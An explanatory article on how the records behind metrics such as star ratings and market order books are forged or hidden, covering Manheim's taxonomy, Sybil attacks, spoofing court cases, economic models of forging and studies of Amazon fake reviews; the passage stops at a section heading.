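# Input spoofing and filtering: how the data behind a metric are forged or hidden, and which defences hold

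## What does it mean to corrupt a metric's inputs rather than its definition?

A metric is a number that someone computes from observed records and uses to judge or choose something, such as a shop's star rating, a video's view count, a page's position in search results or a clinic's published success rate. Metrics can mislead even when nobody cheats, because they measure only roughly what people care about, but they can also mislead because somebody has tampered with the records. A seller can post reviews under the names of invented customers or keep angry customers from posting. The site's formula still works as designed, but the rating is wrong because the reviews are false or incomplete. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, named this kind of tampering input spoofing and filtering. Spoofing means adding false records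 to the metric's data. Filtering means hiding or preventing true records, so that those left give a false picture.

### From event to decision

Suppose a customer eats a meal at a restaurant and finds it poor. This is the event. She gives it two stars on a review site, which creates a record. The site averages her rating with everyone else's into an aggregate, say 3.5, and a stranger looking for dinner uses that figure to make a decision. He wants to know how much he would enjoy eating there. That is the goal behind the metric, and he cannot observe it until he has eaten.

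Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, put this predicament formally. The goal is a function G(s) that gives every state s of the world a value. The person who has to choose does not know G and acts on a metric M(s) instead, for instance by accepting every state in which M(s) reaches some threshold c. Their notation skips the stage of the record, and it pays to put that stage back. Let R be the records that honest reporting would have produced, R′ the records that the site actually holds, and f the formula that turns records into a number. If the goal has the same scale as the metric, the total error splits in two:

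f(R′) − G = [f(R′) − f(R)] + [f(R) − G]

The left-hand bracket is the error from forged or missing records. The right-hand bracket is the error from the definition, which would remain even if every record were true and none were missing. Asking customers a better question can shrink the right-hand bracket, but it doesn't reduce the error from fake customers, which belongs to the left-hand one.

Goodhart's law, the best-known account of how metrics fail, mainly concerns the definition. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the severity depends on the tail of the gap between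 goal and measure. In what they call the weak form of the law, pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, while in the strong form it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not so rare.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric can stop tracking its goal. Whoever uses the metric to choose may select for noise along with quality, push the metric into an extreme region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, or break that relationship by intervening. In the fourth, adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the failure, often because that agent knows which metric the chooser will use. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, accepted the adversarial category but called it "extremely broad compared to the others". The criticism is fair,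 because the category includes both a school that drills its pupils for an exam and one that falsifies their marks.

### Manheim's catalogue

Manheim's later paper, on interacting machine-learning systems, breaks up the adversarial category. It lists five ways that agents pursuing their own metrics can harm one another. Two of these, accidental steering and coordination failure, require no ill will. The other three are adversarial optimization (mode 3), input spoofing and filtering (mode 4), and goal co-option (mode 5), and each involves an opponent who exploits a victim.

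In mode 4, the opponent supplies filtered evidence or inserts fabricated evidence into the data the victim learns from. Manheim gives three toy models of this.

Model 4.1 is input spoofing. The victim receives public data D(xᵢ|t) about the current state of the world, builds a model from them, and uses it to choose actions that return rewards f(x|t). The opponent can generate events xᵢ and so poison what the victim learns. A shopper who checks an average rating before buying is also a victim in this sense, but with a very simple model.

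In Model 4.2, active input spoofing, the victim now practises active learning, meaning that it chooses which data to collect. The opponent can craft sources that seem especially useful, so that the victim collects the poisoned data itself. For example, a review site might ask for extra ratings only from accounts whose past reviews readers found helpful, and a forger could spend months building up such accounts. Manheim's own examples are honeypots, which are decoys set out to attract the victim, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

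Model 4.3, input filtering, has the same set-up as Model 4.1, except that the opponent hides true evidence instead of inventing false evidence. The aim is to systematically change the distribution of events that the victim sees. Manheim adds that selective filtering can have effects similar to those of false data in systems where nobody can generate arbitrary false data points. For example, a site that accepts reviews only from people whose cards it has charged makes fake reviews hard to post, but a seller can still talk an unhappy buyer out of posting.

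For rating systems he names both routes, false reviews and discouraging the people likely to be the least or the most satisfied. A rival would want to discourage the satisfied ones. None of the models includes a price for a forged record or a limit on how many the opponent can make, so they show that the failure can happen but not how large it could be.

In adversarial optimization, mode 3, the opponent leaves the evidence true but uses its understanding of how the victim chooses to steer the victim towards cases the victim handles badly. Manheim's simplest example is a chess program that picks the openings in which its opponent plays worst. Every move in such a game is real. In one of his models, the victim sees a noisy reading of what it wants, and the opponent selects cases where the noise is large, so the victim mistakes error for quality.

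Goal co-option, mode 5, requires more access than spoofing. The opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite its reward function, intercept its output or change its stored data and labels. Someone who breaks into a review site's database and turns one-star ratings into fives is engaging in goal co-option, although the average changes just as it would if they had hidden the ones and posted the fives. Spoofers submit reviews the same way any customer can, so passwords and access controls do not keep them out. Manheim notes that breaking in can still appeal to an attacker where false data are impossible to produce or easy to spot, because changing inputs during training may leave less obvious traces.

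### A shop with 100 reviews

Suppose a shop has 100 honest reviews: 20 with one star, 10 with two, 10 with three, 20 with four and 40 with five. The stars add up to 350, so the mean is 3.50.

| What the shop does | Reviews shown | Sum of stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 350 | 3.50 |
| Adds 20 forged fives | 120 | 450 | 3.75 |
| Hides the 20 ones | 80 | 330 | 4.125 |
| Adds 72 forged fives | 172 | 710 | 4.128 |

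Hiding 20 reviews raises the mean by 0.625, and forging 20 raises it by 0.25. To match the larger increase by forging alone, the shop needs 72 fake five-star reviews, the smallest whole number k for which (350 + 5k)/(100 + k) is at least 4.125.

Hiding ones raises the mean more than forging fives here, for two reasons. A one is 2.5 stars below the honest mean, while a five is only 1.5 above it. Each forged review also increases the number of reviews being averaged, so the next forgery counts for less, whereas each hidden review reduces that number. For a shop with 100 honest reviews, hiding 20 ones beats forging 20 fives only if the honest mean is above 2.6. If the mean is 2.0, forging 20 fives adds half a star, while hiding 20 ones adds a quarter.

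Filtering can also raise an average further than spoofing can. If the shop hides all 60 reviews below five stars, its average becomes a perfect 5.0, which no number of forged five-star reviews can achieve while one honest lower rating remains. Spoofing can raise a count such as total views, whereas filtering can only lower it.

### One forger, many accounts

One person could post all 72 forged fives from separate accounts. That person would be one of 101 people who posted but would hold 42 percent of the accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on peer-to-peer computer networks, distinguishes entities, the real participants, from identities, which are all that other participants perceive of them. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. Sybil identities are many accounts that one party controls and presents as independent.

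This matters for any system that relies on most participants being honest. Douceur showed that if such a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities and each cheat presents g of them, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of cheats. A rating that still works when a tenth of its accounts are false can therefore tolerate one cheat in every 200 participants if each cheat runs 20 accounts.

Douceur proved that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic. Two strangers can show directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not have done alone, such as storing a large amount of data or solving a puzzle within a time limit. A cheat with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass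 as ten people. If the system does not test all identities at the same moment, the cheat can reuse the same resources for each one in turn and create any number of them. Review sites have a central operator, so the proof does not rule out a defence, but the operator still has to find out which accounts share an owner.

### Where the line is hard to draw

An order to buy or sell on a futures exchange is a real offer that anybody can accept until the trader cancels it, so it is less obviously a false record than an invented review is. Manheim contrasts two ways of luring other traders into a price movement. Some traders start the movement with actual trades. He classifies this as adversarial optimization, because the market has changed and the victims misread a true change. Others post orders that they will quickly cancel, which is input spoofing because the orders are false evidence.

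In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple, writing for a US federal appeals court, explained spoofing with an example about corn. A trader wants to buy at $3.00 a bushel while the market stands at $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00 and then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on, until the market looks full of sellers and the price drops. His small order goes through, and within milliseconds he cancels the large ones. Coscia's software did this in both directions, buying low and then selling high, in about two-thirds of a second. Over some ten weeks in 2011, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned $1.4 million. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones.

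Coscia argued that his orders were "tradeable" and carried real market risk, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders anyway. Ripple answered that what matters is the trader's intent when placing the order. A stop-loss order, which sells once the price reaches a set level, may never lead to a trade, but the trader intends it to if the price reaches that level. Coscia's program withdrew the large orders after a set time, as soon as someone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through.

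The same court returned to the point in *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (Flaum, 2022), which concerned orders for precious metals that two traders had placed by hand. In the passage that the Securities Industry Commentator reprints, the court granted that a trader who places an order does not certify that he will never cancel it. But he does signal an intent to buy or sell, and if he conceals a plan to cancel, he is telling a half-truth. The same reasoning applies to metrics. By convention, a record means that something happened, in this case that somebody wished to trade, and it is false if that event never took place.

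Defendants in a later case, decided in 2025, argued that spoofing misrepresents supply and demand rather than any characteristic of the asset, so the other parties received exactly what they had paid for. The court upheld the convictions, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports. The traders' premise is still quite a good description of spoofing, because they forged the evidence about who wanted the asset while the asset itself was as promised.

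Filtering also happens in markets. In Manheim's example, a trader moves a transaction into a dark pool, a private trading venue, to hide it from others. An earlier draft of his list, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, includes a case that combines filtering with forgery, in which a trader makes two transactions that cancel out and only one is reported. The reported trade is real, but hiding the other creates a false impression of activity, just as a forged record would.

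What counts as a forged input also depends on whose metric it is. Mondaq's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* describes a July 2026 settlement between the US futures regulator and a former congressman who had traded contracts on whether he himself would attend the State of the Union address. The regulator found that he had moved the price with misleading posts about his plans and then sold at a profit; he did not admit wrongdoing. For the other traders, his posts were forged inputs. For someone who read the contract's price as a forecast, the inputs were the trades, which could all be sincere and still produce a worthless forecast because the forgery was in the posts that traders relied on.

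A real buyer who takes money for praise is a different problem, because the purchase is genuine and only the opinion is in doubt. If she would have given three stars but gives five in return for a refund, her review is a forged input. Checking that she bought the product will not catch it, which is part of the trouble with paid reviews on Amazon. If she loved the product and took the money for the bother of writing, her five stars are true, and the distortion comes from the seller's choice of whom to pay, which is a form of filtering. Readers cannot tell the two cases apart, and they assume nobody paid for the opinion. On the court's half-truth reasoning, a hidden payment that depends on praise is therefore probably best classed as spoofing in both cases.

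When a school teaches to the test, the error lies in the metric's definition, not its inputs. The pupils sit the exam and the marks accurately record their answers, but the link between marks and learning weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill before two tests whose scores were correlated. Scores rise and the correlation is likely to fall, though the pupils need not be worse off overall. The teacher would be spoofing the inputs by handing in false marks, and the school would be filtering them by sending its weakest pupils on an outing on exam day.

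A firm that invites only its happy customers to review is filtering, provided that R means the records that would have come in had the firm treated all its customers alike. This case is the hardest to classify because the firm forges nothing, hides nothing and stops nobody from posting. The test is whether an event's chance of becoming a record depends on how the event turned out. Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers, with opinions in the same proportions as the 100 reviews above, and one in ten posts without being asked. The mean is 3.50. Now the shop writes to the 600 who would give four or five stars, and three in ten of them post instead of one in ten. The site then shows 220 reviews, all of them true, with a mean of 4.14, slightly higher than if the shop had hidden every one-star review. If the shop had written to all 1,000 and three in ten had posted, there would be 300 reviews and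 the mean would still be 3.50.

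## When does forging pay, and how much information does the metric keep?

Economists have worked out a forger's incentives, which Manheim's models leave out, and how far readers should trust a score that others can fake. The two depend on each other because when forging gets easier, sensible readers rely on the score less, which reduces the incentive to forge it.

### The forger's calculation

The shop with 100 honest reviews and a mean of 3.50 needs 100(m − 3.5)/(5 − m) forged five-star reviews to reach a mean of m. That is 50 reviews for a mean of 4.0, 200 for 4.5 and 1,400 for 4.9. The cost of forgery is what the forger spends and does not get back to move the metric by a given amount. It therefore rises faster than the rating, and it is ten times as high for a shop with 1,000 honest reviews and the same mean.

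Suppose a fake review costs $10 and each extra star is worth $4,000 in profit. Suppose also that one time in five, the site discovers the fakes before they bring in any customers and fines the shop $3,000.

| Mean the shop aims for | Forged fives | Their cost | 0.8 × value of extra stars | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 50 | $500 | $1,600 | $600 | $500 |
| 4.3 | 115 | $1,150 | $2,560 | $600 | $810 |
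| 4.5 | 200 | $2,000 | $3,200 | $600 | $600 |
| 4.75 | 500 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $600 | −$1,600 |

The shop profits most at about 4.3. If fakes cost $20 each, it would aim for about 4.0 and barely break even. Raising the penalty to about $7,100 would also eliminate the profit, but a smaller increase would change nothing, because a fixed penalty affects whether the shop forges, not how much. In practice, a large batch of fakes is probably easier to spot, which gives the shop another reason to use fewer.

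*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) counts damage to reputation and the discomfort of lying among the drawbacks of forging, along with money, fines and, for people who change their real behaviour to fool an algorithm, inconvenience. Some inputs are hardly worth attacking, because people game a decision system only if they can alter some trait enough to change the outcome without too much expense or trouble to themselves (*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, 2026). For example, a borrower can pay down a credit card the week before she applies for a loan, but she can't easily give herself a longer credit history.

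### How much of the quality differences a score explains

The $4,000 in the example depends on how much buyers rely on ratings, which should in turn depend on how much forging they expect. Frankel and Kartik (2019) solve for reliance and forging together in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, and a simplified version of their model gives usable numbers.

Suppose sellers differ in quality, with a variance of 1, and honest reporting gives each seller a score equal to its quality. A seller can inflate its score by an amount a at a cost of a²/(2g), where g is its gaming ability, which reflects its skill, access to cheap fakes and lack of scruples. Buyers raise their opinion of a seller by w for every point of score, so inflation earns the seller w·a. The seller inflates its score until the marginal cost, a/g, equals the marginal gain, w, so a = g·w.

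Forging does harm only when g differs between sellers. If every seller had the same g, forging would still be wasteful, but all scores would rise by the same amount, and buyers who knew the average inflation would subtract it. Suppose instead that half the sellers have g = 1, the other half have g = 3, and w is 0.68. The weak forgers inflate their scores by 0.68 points and the strong forgers by 2.05. Buyers subtract the average, 1.36, which leaves the weak forgers' scores 0.68 too low and the strong forgers' 0.68 too high.

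Let k be the standard deviation of g, which is 1 in this example, and suppose that gaming ability has nothing to do with quality. Scores then have a variance of 1 + k²w², of which quality contributes 1. A buyer who fits a straight line to such data finds that an extra point of score goes with 1/(1 + k²w²) extra points of quality, so this is the weight she should use. Sellers, however, have already reacted to w. The weight settles only where the two agree:

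w(1 + k²w²) = 1

The fraction 1/(1 + k²w²) is also the share of quality differences that the score explains, so the weight w measures how informative the score still is. The mean squared error of buyers' estimates is 1 − w, compared with 1 if they had no score.

| k | Weight, and share of quality differences explained | Mean squared error | Best weight if buyers can commit to it | Mean squared error |
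|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.16 | 0.771 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0.036 | 0.946 |

If forging becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, every g grows tenfold and k goes from 1 to 10. Buyers respond by giving the score less weight, and it then explains 20 percent of the quality differences instead of 68. If they kept the old weight of 0.68, the score would explain only 2 percent, and their mean squared error would be about 22, so they would do much better to ignore ratings. The lower weight also makes forging less worthwhile, so sellers in the model spend slightly less on it than before, although the average score is inflated nearly three times as much.

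Higher stakes make a score less informative, just as easier forgery does. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the incentive to raise a score grows, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done without the incentive. It also shows that giving more observers access to the data can make the data less informative for those who already had them. In the simplified model, if a second group of buyers, as valuable as the first, starts to use the same rating, the gain from inflating it doubles and k in effect rises from 1 to 2. The share of quality differences that the rating explains then falls from 0.68 to 0.50 for both groups.

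In this model, partly successful enforcement can reduce the number of fakes and still make a rating less informative. Suppose that every seller has g = 2, so buyers can correct for forging perfectly. If a crackdown then stops half the sellers, the average inflation falls, but k rises from 0 to 1, and the share that the score explains falls from 100 to 68 percent. This result depends on buyers knowing the average inflation exactly, which real buyers don't, so it is no argument for leaving forgers alone.

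### Using the score less than it deserves

The right half of the table covers a buyer who can commit to a weight in advance. At k = 1 she should choose 0.59, although 0.68 is the best reply to the forging that 0.68 provokes. A small cut from 0.68 reduces her accuracy very little, because she was already making the best use of the data, but it also makes sellers forge less, which improves the data straight away. Her error falls from 0.318 to 0.289, of which 0.258 comes from the remaining forging and only 0.031 from underweighting the score.

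The lower weight is hard to keep to. Once sellers forge less, the scores justify a weight of 0.74, but if the buyer raises the weight to that level, sellers will forge more until it is back at 0.68. A single shopper has no reason to underweight the scores, because no seller changes its forging in response to her. Frankel and Kartik therefore address their advice to firms large enough to change sellers' behaviour. They suggest that Google, when ranking pages, should give less weight to features that site owners can manipulate than the current data would justify, and that Amazon should do the same with reviews. Among many competing lenders or colleges, one that underuses the data just falls behind the rest.

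The gain is modest, about 9 percent of the error at k = 1 and 4 percent at k = 10, but it can be much larger if the worst sellers are the best forgers. Frankel and Kartik find extreme cases of this kind in which the score is almost worthless without commitment and almost perfect with it. They consider only straight-line rules for turning scores into decisions and acknowledge that other rules would typically do better.

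A platform that doubts it will stick to its own rules for using a metric can instead limit what it observes, because not looking at a number is easier than looking at it and then disregarding it. Whitmeyer (2019) finds that a decision-maker can get more information out of someone by limiting what she herself can observe. In a large class of games where she has only two actions, this works as well as a binding promise about how she will act.

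### Who forges more?

In the cases so far, gaming ability was unrelated to quality. If their correlation is 0.5, the score at k = 1 explains 85 percent of the quality differences, because the strongest forgers are mostly good sellers who roughly deserve their high scores. If the correlation is −0.5, the score explains 47 percent. Frankel and Kartik think a negative correlation is plausible on a sales platform, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may well skimp on the product too.

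Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, proved that forging can leave readers better informed than honesty would. Manipulation makes a forum more informative if better firms do more of it, and less informative if worse firms do. This cannot happen in the weight model, where honest scores are exact and forging can't add information. In Dellarocas's model honest opinions are imprecise, so the extra anonymous praise from good firms helps readers tell them from bad ones.

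Whether better or worse firms manipulate more depends on which of them gain more from extra manipulation, after paying for the fakes. A good restaurant might gain more from a fake review because the customers it brings in are more likely to return. But it may also have enough honest praise already to need no fakes. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, and the effect of fakes on real buyers has to be measured.

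Forging can leave firms worse off even where it helps readers. Dellarocas found that, in a broad class of settings where honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality and society as a whole would be strictly better off if nobody could manipulate. Firms forge anyway, in what he calls a "rat race", because readers discount everyone's praise. In the earlier example with g = 1 and g = 3, buyers take 1.36 points, more than a standard deviation of quality, off the score of a seller who has forged nothing. Dellarocas adds that making forging costlier through technology reduces the waste, and that as user-contributed content grows, firms gain more from such technology than consumers do.

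### Readers who take praise at face value

Every buyer in the weight model knows how common forging is. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a consumer reads one review, which gives the product's quality as a number between 0 and 1. The review may come from a real customer who reports the quality truthfully, or from a faker who doesn't know it and only wants a sale. Some consumers are naive and believe the review, while the others are aware and adjust for the chance that it is fake.

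A faker who always claimed the maximum would fool only naive consumers, because aware ones would learn to ignore that claim. Fakers therefore spread their claims between some threshold and 1, favouring the higher end. Higher claims persuade naive consumers more and aware consumers less, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel out, so every fake is equally persuasive on average. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that half of all reviewers are fakers, and that a consumer who sees no review buys half the time. Knapp's equation then gives a 76 percent chance of a purchase after a fake review if half of consumers are naive, and 59 percent if almost none are, because even aware consumers can't rule out that the praise is real.

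In Knapp's model, teaching consumers about fake reviews helps some and hurts others. Those who learn make better decisions, and those who remain naive also gain, because fakers switch to milder claims that appeal to sceptics. But consumers who were already aware lose, because mild fakes are harder to tell from real reviews. The total effect is positive when almost everyone or almost no one is naive, and Knapp's numerical examples suggest it is also positive in between.

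The result depends on readers not knowing who is lying. Knapp contrasts it with a 2007 model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which the sender is always biased and aware readers know by how much, so they undo the exaggeration completely, as buyers in the weight model do when all sellers have the same g. Naive readers restrain the sender, because if they believe too large an exaggeration they go further than even he would like. As their number shrinks, they restrain him less, he exaggerates more, and the remaining naive readers are worse off. Knapp's assumption seems to fit anonymous reviews better, since some reviewers are honest and readers can't see which.

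He also lets honest reviewers choose what to write, and shows that forging by others can distort their reviews. Those who want to help other consumers understate the quality of excellent products, because aware readers find a moderate review more credible. This benefit outweighs the harm to naive readers, who take the understatement literally.

### Pass marks

The weight model assumes that each extra point is worth the same, but many decisions are pass or fail. A car has to meet an emissions standard, for example, and a shopper may filter out everything below four stars. If passing is worth V and inflating a score by d still costs d²/(2g), a seller who falls short of the mark by d will forge when d is at most √(2gV). Sellers who already pass have no need to forge, and for those further below the mark, forging costs more than passing is worth. If forging becomes ten times cheaper, the largest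 gap worth forging becomes about 3.2 times as large.

If g is the same for everyone, the examiner can set the mark √(2gV) above the quality she wants. Sellers who deserve to pass but score too low will forge their way up, and the rest will find it too expensive. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best possible test relies on this "productive falsification" by those who deserve approval. In one of their illustrations, true quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2, the examiner wants to approve anything from 0 upwards, approval is worth 1, and raising the measured quality by d costs γd/(1 + d). When γ is 2, she sets the mark at 1. Reaching it from quality 0 costs exactly what approval is worth, and reaching it from any lower quality costs more, so she sorts the products perfectly even though many of the results are false.

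As forging gets cheaper, even the top mark becomes too low to keep bad products away. This happens at γ = 1.3, where the top mark is 2, and the examiner has to approve some bad products at random to reduce the incentive to forge. A product just short of the standard gets through 13 percent of the time. At γ = 1 she must also turn away a fifth of the good products. When forging costs nothing, she learns nothing from the test unless she can detect falsification. Detection helps because she can discount a good grade more when she sees more falsification behind it. Perez-Richet and Skreta's 2018 draft built on that idea, and the best test in it gives the examiner at least half the value of full information.

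This remedy fails when sellers differ in g. If V is 0.5, a seller with g = 1 can reach a mark one point above its true quality, while a seller with g = 3 can reach one 1.73 points above. If the mark is set one point above the desired standard, substandard sellers with g = 1 fail, but those with g = 3 can pass if they are no more than 0.73 below the standard. Perez-Richet and Skreta avoid the problem by assuming that the examiner knows what forging costs. That is reasonable for a well-understood emissions test but not for a marketplace with thousands of anonymous sellers.

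### Attacks on rivals

A competitor can also forge reviews to lower a seller's score, which the weight model leaves out, and this is often cheaper than raising one's own. Dragging the shop with 100 reviews from 3.5 to 3.0 takes 25 forged one-star reviews, half as many five-star reviews as the shop needs to climb to 4.0. If the shop's honest mean were 4.5, it would fall just below 4.0 after 17 forged one-star reviews, while no number of five-star reviews could raise it by half a star. Attackers probably hold back because customers who turn away from the victim may go to any of its competitors, so an attack makes most sense where there are few of them.

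Attacks are a second source of noise for readers. If they vary as much from one seller to another as self-promotion does, and independently of it, k² doubles from 1 to 2 and the share of quality differences explained falls from 0.68 to 0.59. Knapp's extended model also includes hostile fakers, who keep to the bottom of the scale while promoters keep to the top, so neither group changes its behaviour because of the other.

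People may also profit from correcting a forgery. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market whose price serves as a forecast, and adds a trader who wants to push that price towards a target of his own. When the other traders are unsure of his target, its average level has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate on average, because the other traders can make more money by trading against him and so have more reason to become informed. Customer ratings lack this incentive, since a customer earns nothing by posting an honest rating to offset a fake one.

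## What do fake reviews do to ratings, sales and buyers?

Fake reviews may trick people into buying bad products, or they may mainly help good new products get noticed. Both are possible in theory, and researchers could not settle the question while they had to guess which sellers were paying for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) avoided this problem by recording which Amazon sellers were recruiting reviewers.

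### A purchase, five stars and a refund

The sellers recruit in private Facebook groups, which anyone can find by searching the site for "Amazon Review". In 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day, though many members and requests probably appeared in several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

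To buy fake reviews on Amazon, a seller posts a photo of the product and offers a refund in exchange for a five-star review. Interested buyers send a private message and receive search keywords instead of a link, which makes the scheme harder for Amazon to detect. They find the product, buy it with their own money, and are told to wait ten days before posting the review, ideally a long one with photos. The seller then repays them through PayPal. About 15 percent of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers often work through brokers and accept only reviewers who live in the United States and have reviewed before (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024, *Misinformation and Mistrust*).

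Amazon marks the resulting review as a "verified purchase", which is accurate even if the reviewer never opened the box. In the Facebook groups, reviewers get their money back only if they give five stars. Amazon has at times allowed another kind of rewarded review, in which reviewers normally disclose that the product was free and get it whatever rating they give.

Suppose a product sells for $24, about the median price in these data, and costs the seller $8 to supply. Under Gandhi and colleagues' assumptions, a fake review without a commission costs the seller about $14: $8 for the product, $3.60 in Amazon's fees, $1.57 in sales tax and 74 cents for PayPal. None of this pays for writing the review, so using AI to write it would save the seller little.

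If a seller pays someone to buy a rival's $24 product and give it one star, he spends about $26, because the rival keeps the proceeds of the sale. This expense roughly cancels the advantage attackers had in the example of the shop with 100 reviews, where lowering the mean rating by half a star took half as many fake reviews as raising it by the same amount. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that attacking rivals is far less profitable than self-promotion.

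### What the reviews do for a seller

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, covers about 1,500 Amazon products that research assistants picked from the groups between October 2019 and June 2020. Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews a week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. The rating increase started to fade after two weeks. In an early draft, He and colleagues put the average gain at only 0.08 stars and found that ratings returned to their old level within two to four weeks. The products also ranked higher in Amazon's search results, and this lasted longer than the rise in ratings.

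Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, including the reviewers' own purchases. The early draft reports about seven extra reviews a week, so we can learn little from the extra units about how many other customers the reviews attracted. Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more at the same time.

To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge gained few or no lasting positive reviews, so their products can serve as a control group. Compared with this group, products whose sellers had recruited at other times improved their sales rank (Amazon's ordering of products by how fast they sell) by about 16 percent, which is not the same as 16 percent more sales. The comparison should also remove the effect of the reviewers'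 own purchases, provided that the control group's recruits bought the products too.

The estimate depends on the unlucky sellers being otherwise similar to the rest. To test this, He and colleagues checked that Amazon had not singled out particular products and that sales of both sets had followed similar trends beforehand. However, the purge coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the United States, when demand changed much more for some goods than for others. The method accounts for shocks that hit every product in the same week, but not for one that hit the control products harder.

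### After the buying stops

Eight weeks after a seller's last observed request for reviews, the average rating of new reviews had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1, the share of one-star reviews had risen, and sales had dropped. Part of the fall in ratings is automatic, because the seller was no longer paying for five-star reviews, but 4.1 is also below the products' average of 4.3 before the buying began.

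A rough calculation supports this. At the peak, about half of the weekly reviews were extra, and the overall average was 4.5. If all the extra reviews were fives, the rest averaged only about 4.0, below the earlier average of 4.3. Either ordinary buyers had become less satisfied, or the earlier average already included fakes from campaigns that the research assistants had missed.

He and colleagues conclude that most of these products were poor and that the fake reviews deceived people into buying them. In a longer draft, they acknowledge that ratings are an imperfect guide to how well off buyers are, because someone who expected an excellent product may give one star to a mediocre one that she would otherwise have given three. But their analysis of the text shows that the one-star reviews focus more on product quality, which fits the simpler explanation that the products were bad.

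### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

Unlike market data, an experiment can show what the same shoppers would have chosen without the fake reviews. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 10,000 British adults to shop on an imitation of Amazon in February 2020. The consumer organisation Which? paid for the research.

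Each participant chose a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then picked one of five equally priced products. Some participants later received their choice for free, which gave participants a reason to choose well. Which? had tested all the products and, in each category, had named one a Best Buy and another a Don't Buy, with the other three in between. Participants did not see these verdicts.

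Akesson and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups, and any fakes promoted the Don't Buy product. One group saw no fakes. Another saw an inflated star rating of 4.8 instead of the true rating, which was between 2.9 and 3.8 depending on the category. A third saw the inflated stars and glowing written reviews, and a fourth saw clumsier texts in which, for example, the reviewer admitted being paid. For the fifth group, the written fakes came with an endorsement from the platform. The sixth group saw the same page as the fifth, plus a warning at the top that some reviews were false and tips for spotting them.

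Inflated star ratings raised the share of people choosing the worst product by 5.8 percentage points, from roughly 10 or 11 percent to 16. Part of this effect may come from search position, because the higher rating also moved the product up the page. Adding fake written reviews raised the share by about another 6 points and reduced the share choosing the Best Buy by 3.6 points. Clumsy fakes worked about as well as careful ones, perhaps because some people didn't read them. Fewer participants in the group shown clumsy fakes said they had read the reviews.

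Even suspicious readers have some reason to respond to praise. Akesson and colleagues describe a shopper who thinks that a review is genuine with probability q and otherwise fake, and that fake reviews are always positive. Suppose a product's quality is the share of genuine reviewers who would like it, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so her first estimate is 0.50. A positive review raises her estimate to 0.67 if she is certain that it is genuine, to 0.56 if q is 0.5, and to 0.51 if q is 0.1. In the experiment, people who distrusted reviews were still harmed, though less than those who trusted them. Frequent online shoppers were affected more than others, so experience did not seem to protect them.

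To measure the harm in money, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and asked how much they would pay. Each person named a maximum price and bought only if a randomly drawn price was no higher, so no one had a reason to understate or exaggerate. Someone who would value the good headphones at $30 and the bad ones at $10, but chose the bad ones because of fake reviews, counts as having lost $20. On this measure, inflated stars and written fakes together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

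The warning reduced the harm by 44 percent. It cut the share of people choosing the worst product by 23 percent, but they chose mediocre products instead, and the share choosing the Best Buy did not rise. No group saw the warning on a page without fake reviews, so the experiment does not show whether warnings also make people avoid good products with honest ratings. The fake reviews were also fixed, whereas fakers in Knapp's model respond to better-informed consumers by making milder claims. A permanent warning might therefore work less well than a new one.

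Akesson and colleagues chose conditions in which fake reviews could do a lot of damage. Every shopper who saw fake reviews saw them on the worst product, its rating rose by 1.43 stars on average, and every shopper had to choose a product. Shoppers' losses on a real site depend on how often they come across such a product and what other options they have.

### Separating misinformation from mistrust

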